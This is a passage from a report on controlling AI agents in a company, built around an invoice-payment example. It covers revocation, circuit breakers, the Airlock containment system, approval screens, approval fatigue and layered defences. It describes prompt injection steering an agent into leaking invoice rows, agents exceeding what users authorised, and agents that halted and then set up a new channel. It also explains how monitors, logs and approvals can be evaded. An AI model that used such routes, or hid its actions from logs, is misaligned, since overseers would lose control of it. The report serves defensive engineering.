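Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must approve each action before it runs. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate blocks the run's remaining actions. It prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. However, it protects only against actions that pass through it.

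Zhu and Wang extend this idea to tasks spread across several services. The company first stops issuing credentials under the task's authority. Each service then installs a fence, a check that refuses late actions under that authority, and accounts for messages still in transit. The system reports the authority as finished, still active or unknown, and a service that fails to answer counts as unknown. In their scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after the company retired the authority without installing fences. The action failed once the fences were in place. The tests involved no real service providers.

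A company can require such fences only for its own agents and, as Reid and colleagues note, has no such reach over a supplier's.

### Credentials that outlive the task

Credentials are hardest to revoke when agents can delegate them without contacting a server, as with macaroons, because the issuer may not know who has a copy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation along chains of such tokens "largely unsolved". The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework partly addresses the problem by letting a login system notify other services of a revocation almost immediately.

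An orphaned agent is a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent agent has stopped. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which work only while the parent regularly proves it is still running. If the parent had to do this every 30 seconds, an orphaned payment agent would lose access about 30 seconds after the last proof, though the exact time depends on the system's clocks and keys. A network fault that interrupted the proofs could also lock out healthy agents.

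Revocation can remove too much or too little of an agent's authority. Suppose the records agent is working for both a clerk and an auditor when the company withdraws the clerk's authority. *VERA* (2026) revokes a single delegation link and keeps an agent active if it has another valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must explicitly switch to the auditor's authority, so that it cannot use the shared account to continue the clerk's work.

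Short lifetimes limit the damage when revocation is slow, but they work less well for fast agents. If an agent performs v actions per second and its token remains valid for Δt seconds after the company tries to revoke it, the agent can still perform up to

v × Δt

actions. At two payments per second, a token with five minutes left allows 600 payments. A token limited to n uses allows at most n, whatever the agent's speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) found no violations of this limit in 120 experimental runs. The limit applies to each credential separately, so the payment service still needs its own cap on the total.

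### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker suspends an agent automatically when its behaviour crosses a threshold. For example, the accounts-payable application could freeze payments to a supplier whose bank details changed shortly before a large payment.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division. They want circuit breakers to act without waiting for a person. To contain an incident, they recommend revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and restricting data, all at once. They also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. The riskiest agents would be running during those 30 days, so fixed limits on time and spending are particularly useful then.

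OpenAI would restrict automatic responses to narrow measures that the company has approved in advance, leaving people to judge serious or ambiguous incidents. This is compatible with a circuit breaker if the breaker only pauses activity. Freezing one supplier's payments for an hour is easy to reverse, but deleting its record may not be. A narrow breaker also makes it harder for an attacker to stop the whole business by triggering it deliberately.

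*Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation with a canary, a fake credential planted as bait. Three attacking agents lost access the first time they used it, and the gateway denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept working. In another run, six agents managed only about five model turns each in three minutes, and their budgets, not the gateway, contained them. A legitimate agent whose prompt contained the correct key used the bait anyway and also lost access, so using a canary does not prove malice.

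### Airlock: a record of who read what

Stopping one agent does not help much if others have already read its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces bad data through a group of agents and blocks the actions that data could affect. The system was motivated partly by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which the AI evaluation organisation METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Halting the experiments did not end the problem because newly started agents set up another way to communicate.

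Airlock organises agents in a tree, in which each parent delegates tasks to its children. Each child has narrower authority than its parent, as in *Bounded Agents*. A supervising program on each computer holds the credentials, checks every message and outside action, and ends tasks that exceed their time or resource limits. It also lets responders pause a task, block its output, hold a single action or revoke a permission.

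Agents on different branches of the tree may read the same file, so the tree alone cannot show how far bad data has spread. The supervising programs therefore log every read, message and action. Airlock combines the logs into a provenance graph, which records what data each agent run received and what it produced.

When an alert identifies a faulty item, Airlock follows the graph forward. Its taint rule is that an item or run is tainted if it is the source of the fault, or if it used something after that thing had become tainted. The timing matters, as the false vendor record shows:

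| Time | Event | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A payment run reads V-203's record and pays invoice 1046 | No, because the record was still correct |
| 9:05 | The import writes the wrong account number to the record | Yes, as the source |
| 9:10 | A new payment run reads the record and schedules invoice 1047 for 9:30 | Yes |
| 9:12 | A forecasting run reads the details of the scheduled payment | Yes |
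| 9:14 | A separate payment run pays V-871, using only that supplier's record | No |
| 9:15 | An employee reports the wrong account number | The alert starts the trace |

The separate runs matter because Airlock would also have marked V-871's payment as tainted if the same payment agent had handled it in the conversation that contained V-203's false record.

Data labels would not have caught this error, because the account number came from the company's own trusted records. Airlock can act after someone discovers that trusted data is wrong, but it shares a weakness with labels in that it tracks exposure rather than influence. Unless a run declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats all of them as used. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three pieces of outdated text caused Airlock to mark 11 of 22 message-board entries as tainted. Agents that read the faulty text to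 repair it triggered further rounds of containment.

### Full quarantine and the cheaper cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine, which pauses every tainted run, blocks the run's output and holds its pending actions. In the example, the 9:30 payment and the forecast stop, while payments to V-871 continue.

The alternative is to block only the paths to protected actions, which the company chooses in advance. If it protects payments but not forecasts, the forecast can continue. Airlock draws a graph of the current runs, pending actions and possible next steps, then looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates the tainted runs from all protected actions. Let C be a set of switches and c(a) the estimated amount of healthy work that switch a would interrupt. Airlock minimises

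Σ c(a) for all a in C,

on the condition that no path remains from a tainted run to a protected action.

For instance, pausing the V-203 payment run might have a disruption score of 3 because the forecast depends on the run. Revoking the run's permission to pay might score 1, and holding the payment already scheduled might score 0.1. Airlock chooses the last two switches because together they block both ways of sending the money, with a total score of only 1.1.

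Airlock does not rely on a switch to stop an action due within 450 milliseconds, because by default it allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for the command to take effect. It can also impose broader temporary holds, then release the unnecessary ones after every relevant computer has confirmed the blocks and Airlock has read their logs. In the main tests, Airlock reached this point in a median of 0.18 seconds. Its formal guarantee starts there, so an action could still go ahead between the alert and the confirmation.

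### What happened to the lamps

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a smart-home service in which a planner gave an assistant a schedule containing an error. The assistant answered questions and controlled a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. In the late-alert test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The table gives averages over five runs.

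| Response to the late alert | Faulty lamp commands | Faulty answers | Correct answers | Unrelated automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the source's output | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, cheaper cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

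Rejecting the source's output came too late because the assistant had already read the schedule. Cutting the planner's future links, as G-Safeguard does, still let 11 faulty commands through. Both versions of Airlock stopped all the faulty commands and kept the unrelated automation running.

Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, because both ended the assistant's service. The less disruptive cut kept the assistant replying, but none of its answers were correct because the error was already in its memory. If employees act on such answers, the company should treat the answers as protected and stop them too.

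The cut was more useful than full quarantine when only part of the data was wrong. In a test with real language models, agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a calendar with one false booking. When the error entered through the main planner, the assistant answered none of six questions under full quarantine, but answered five correctly with the cut. Neither method allowed a wrong lamp command or room announcement after the alert.

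Stopping the team also worked less well when bad data crossed between teams. Across 54 runs of seven other workflows, stopping the team prevented every faulty protected action after the alert in only 15 runs, while both versions of Airlock did so in all 54. Full quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work at risk and the cut kept 100%, but a paired comparison found no clear difference between them. The cut needed about twice as many control messages. It clearly kept more work only when faults spread very heavily, when it kept 100% and full quarantine kept 54%.

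### The alert Airlock needs

In these comparisons, Airlock received an accurate alert identifying the source of the fault. In a real company, a detector or a person has to raise that alert. Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their authority or time limits, but a payment based on a false vendor record exceeds neither limit. The alert might have to come from an employee, or from a supplier asking why it has not been paid.

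An alert may also identify only a symptom. Zhan and colleagues tested this by starting containment from the symptom instead of its source. Airlock and two simplified versions of it stopped all later faulty actions in 27 of the 36 runs. They failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had also fed other branches.

Airlock assumes that every relevant action passes through its runtime, so it cannot trace data that an agent sends through an unmonitored channel. It also assumes that the faulty agent does not adapt to evade it. Its scope includes an agent misled by an ordinary prompt injection but excludes an attacker who targets the logs or the supervising programs.

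The prototype also worked poorly on larger systems. With 63 agents, its central coordinator could not read the logs quickly enough, and faulty actions went through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs, although Airlock correctly reported that it had not confirmed containment. An accounts-payable application with four agents is much closer to the size at which the prototype worked.

### The logs responders need

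Responders have to work out which actions the agent attempted, which ones the controls blocked and which ones took effect. OpenAI's minimum list covers the following, which the company could record for invoice 1047:

- **People and agents:** the clerk who started the task, the payment agent and the task's identifier.
- **Context and policy:** the relevant information and rules, with sensitive content removed where possible.
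- **Action:** the call to the payment service and the account it would pay.
- **Decisions:** any approvals, and whether the policy enforcement point allowed the call.
- **Result:** whether money left the account.
- **Links to other logs:** identifiers that connect the entry to the company's existing security records.

When a vendor record is false, the context should include the version of it that each run read. Without it, responders may have to check every recent payment to V-203 and cannot easily find other agents that used the account number.

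The SANS and Amazon specialists recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. OpenAI prefers to minimise private content in the logs, since they could leak it. For routine reads, the company could log a document's version number and hash, and keep the document itself under its usual access controls. In either case, agents should not be able to edit the logs, or a compromised agent could hide what it did.

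### What rollback cannot recover

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It can restore V-203's correct account number if the company has a backup that the agents' credentials cannot reach. Agents that read the false number also need their memories repaired, because Airlock blocks only their outside actions.

Rolling back the application does not reverse a bank transfer. If the saved state predates the payment, the application may have no record of it and may pay again. In one of Zhan and colleagues' comparisons, LangGraph's rollback feature repeated 25 external actions as it reran later steps. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph could also repeat an action when resuming after a pause, whereas three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and avoided this. The payment service should give each payment a unique number and refuse duplicates, even when a restored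 agent requests them.

The company can sometimes compensate for one transaction with another, such as by asking the bank to return a payment, but the recipient may already have moved the money. Disclosure is harder to remedy. The company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back an employee's medical history once a stranger has read it. Intervention is therefore most useful before the agent sends the money or data.

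## Human approval and the combination of controls

An approval step pauses the system before money or data leaves the company, so that a person can decide whether the proposed action may go ahead. Several designs described so far rely on this. Progent requires approval before it widens an agent's permissions, and the Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three risky properties. The protection depends on the person recognising a bad request, which people often fail to do in experiments.

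### What the reviewer needs to see

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A prompt that reads "Allow the payment tool?" gives none of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents' file handling to prompts that displayed a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

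Even a full description of the next action can leave a reviewer without enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by learning where the report's contents came from.

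The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the screen contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
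| Arguments, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

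Hossain and colleagues take the facts on the screen from a trusted log, because a misled agent could describe a harmful action as routine. They also tie each approval to the exact arguments, so an agent that changes the account number afterwards has to ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the prompt should also show whether the user can recover from the action. A screen for invoice 1047 might read:

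```
You asked:    pay invoice 1047, up to €1,200
Effect:       pay €1,150 today; the bank may be unable to return it
Resource:     company current account
Destination:  supplier V-203, account ending 4471
History:      account number changed two days ago, after an e-mail;
              no delivery record for this invoice
```

### Which actions merit approval

OpenAI would require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. If a person checked all 200 of the accounts-payable application's daily payments, at 33 seconds each, the work would take about an hour and 50 minutes a day. People stop reading requests when most of them are legitimate, as these would be.

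The company could instead let ordinary code check routine payments and reserve human approval for a new supplier, changed bank details, a new contract, an unusually large payment, or an invoice without a matching purchase order or delivery record. Reviewing ten such cases a day would take less than six minutes. Code should also decide which cases need approval, because a misled agent might classify its own request as routine. Some actions, such as switching off the payment logs, should be blocked with no option for human approval.

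A reviewer may need more choices than "approve" and "reject". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks for simple confirmation, and the other returns control to a person, who can correct the details before the action runs. The second would suit a genuine invoice with the wrong amount. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval. An employee with a target for clearing invoices, for example, has a reason to approve doubtful ones.

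### Measurements of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

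These figures probably overstate how careless people are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated classifier. The decline over a session is more informative than the overall rate, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who did not.

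In ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone does not prove fatigue, since most of the requests are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which may mean that they read plans more carefully or that they disagree with plans more often. If careful reading is the reason, a company could ask users to approve a complete plan and have code enforce it, instead of asking them about each step.

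Other evidence suggests that a reviewer's activity and confidence are poor signs of careful review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

Some common claims about fatigue have less support. NVIDIA gives no measurements for its warning about frequent approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This conclusion comes from a model of reviewers' behaviour, which the paper did not test on people.

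### Reducing the number of prompts

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests by letting an agent work freely within fixed limits. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It does not explain how it measured this or report whether users examined the remaining prompts more carefully.

Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

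The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the system blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. People in this group individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. In the accounts-payable application, a firm rule such as "never pay an account that changed this week without calling the supplier" would therefore help more than a rule to ask.

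A model can also review requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised, missing 17% of them. It often detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI similarly advises against relying on such a check alone to prevent effects that must never occur automatically.

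### Why layers do not simply multiply

A company might combine a classifier, a set of rules and a human reviewer in the hope that each catches what the others miss. Suppose the first layer misses a share m₁ of attacks, and let m₂|₁ be the share of those missed attacks that the second layer also misses. Together they miss

m₁ × m₂|₁.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, as when a checking agent repeats the first agent's mistakes, they still miss 10%.

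In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how real layers overlap on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
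| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. Using a judge from another vendor helped little. The rules combined better with a judge because the two layers tended to fail on different actions, although Yang stresses that the data do not establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in technical areas they did not cover. The evaluation did not include an adaptive attacker, and one who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

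Improving one layer can also leave overall protection unchanged. An additional set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but it stopped none of the actions that had got past any combination of three judges.

A human reviewer complicates the calculation further. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, so its true miss rate depends on how well that person reviews them. The rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not.

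Anthropic's head-to-head results give some idea of how much a tired reviewer adds to a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of these, so requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses to 110. If the classifier and testers had failed independently, about 100 would have remained, which means their failures overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The human layer added little mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall.

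Such measurements work poorly for strong defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that when a safeguard blocks nearly everything, testing produces too few failures to show whether they coincide with another layer's. A company with several strong layers may therefore be unable to calculate how often they will all fail at once.

### Testing the whole system

Because failures overlap, testing the parts separately can be misleading about the whole system. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on a compound system without language-model agents. Their detector checks a program against known signatures, then uses one machine-learning model to examine the file and another to examine its behaviour when it runs.

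Testing one part of a system separately can understate security, because an earlier layer may alter or remove an attack before it reaches that part. It can also overstate security, because an attacker can concentrate on the few programs that evade every layer. The researchers modified 700 malicious programs under different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In the standard version of the detector, the signature layer stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know its rules, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them.

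Some faster versions skipped the last layer when the second classified a program as harmless with high confidence, so an attacker who fooled the second layer also avoided the last. In the version that was fastest to train, the last layer also learned from far fewer examples and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The results are probably optimistic, because the attacks did not target the behaviour model directly.

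The accounts-payable application could have a similar shortcut if a model decided which payments were routine enough to skip human approval, because an attacker would then need to mislead only that model. To find such weaknesses, the company can send test invoices to the real mailbox, connect the payment service to dummy accounts and count how much money arrives. It should repeat the test with each model's output under the attacker's control, and with an attacker who knows the rules. Reviewers should receive the fraudulent requests mixed in with their usual number of legitimate ones, since a reviewer who sees only one request will probably be more alert.

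### Official and industry guidance

Current guidance consistently recommends limiting agents' access, but differs on how much work a company should give them. Agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026) summarises the document's limits on access and use. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives its advice in *Design principles*. AWS specialists also co-wrote the paper with the SANS Institute that Help Net Security summarised.

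| Guidance | Main request | Role of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's enterprise guide | Limit authority to the task and put controls close to the effect they limit | An independent check before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers |
| AWS's design principles | Give each agent its own identity, separate memory and tools, and test continuously | Critical actions wait for a person |
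| SANS and AWS paper | Refuse every tool call that no policy allows | High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is; low-impact ones can run alone when confidence is high |
| Five Eyes guidance | Never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

The Five Eyes advice is the most restrictive. Read literally, it would rule out an agent that pays invoices, whereas the other three would allow one with suitable controls. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage that puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. A cautious company could follow the advice by having agents prepare payments that only an employee can release.

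OpenAI's guide also refers readers to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from the software-security group OWASP, and to the AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI. A company can use OWASP's list to check its own analysis for missed threats. CAISI has also published a summary of the responses it received about agent security, which sets no requirements.

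The evidence behind the recommendations is thin. OpenAI's guide cites security frameworks and draft standards but gives no measurements of how well its controls work. AWS lists its principles without citing evidence. Help Net Security's account of the SANS paper includes surveys on AI adoption and the cost of breaches but no tests of the recommended controls. Most of this guidance treats human approval as a safeguard for the most serious actions, so the low catch rates in experiments matter greatly for companies that follow it.

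### The accounts-payable application with all its controls

A version of the accounts-payable application with every control would have these layers:

| Control | Harm it limits | Cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened models and filters | Most simple injections fail | Extra checks and some lost tasks | A persistent attacker finds wording that works |
| Plan fixed before reading e-mail | E-mail cannot add a step | Less flexibility | False values enter permitted steps |
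| Data labels | An account number from an e-mail cannot reach the payment tool | Labelling and refused tasks | Trusted records may be wrong |
| Limits on tools and arguments | The agent cannot change bank details or pay an unrelated supplier | Somebody has to write and maintain policies | The agent overpays within the limit |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | A compromised agent can act only on its current task | Identity servers and key management | The agent misuses that task's authority |
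| Sandboxes, egress control and a credential proxy | Programs cannot steal passwords or contact unknown servers | Delay and maintenance | Harm passes through approved services |
| Routing by trusted labels | Supplier e-mail never reaches a weak model | Higher model bills and waits during outages | The approved models can still fail |
| Fixed message fields and divided memory | Unverified claims do not spread between agents | Agents lose useful context | False values fit the permitted fields |
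| Checks in the payment service | Duplicate payments and payments without a delivery record fail | Connections to other systems and delayed invoices | Somebody falsifies a delivery record |
| Human approval of exceptions | Some unusual payments stop | Staff time | The reviewer is tired or deceived |
| Logs and emergency stops | Later payments stop after an alert | Storage, monitoring and practice drills | Money that has already left may be lost |

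The fraudulent e-mail from the first example would now have to get past several controls to change the bank details, but some of these controls share weaknesses. If one employee can edit both vendor and delivery records, a thief who deceives that employee defeats both the data labels and the delivery check. The approval screen would then show the same false records, so the reviewer might not notice the fraud either. Having different employees control the two sets of records would make these layers less likely to fail together.

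Spending caps limit the loss when all other controls fail, but they must allow legitimate payments. If the 200 daily payments average €1,150, the company normally pays out €230,000 a day, so its total cap must be at least that high. The cap for each supplier can be much lower, such as €3,000 a day. If the company then took five working days to notice that a thief had taken over one supplier's account, the thief could receive at most €15,000.

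A company that cannot add every control at once could start with the payment service's checks, supplier caps and tool restrictions. These apply close to where an action takes effect, as OpenAI advises, and require fewer changes to the agents than data labels or fixed plans.

### How many companies use these controls

Reliable figures for individual controls are scarce. McKinsey estimates that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance, according to Help Net Security. The gap appears large, but "governance" could mean anything from a written policy to enforced limits on every tool call, so the figures can't be used to tell how many companies isolate their agents or restrict the agents' credentials.

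Anthropic's usage data are more specific, but they come from a vendor and cover only users of one coding tool. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A company that uses manual approval as a control should therefore check whether employees have turned it off, and set the permission mode centrally where the product allows it.
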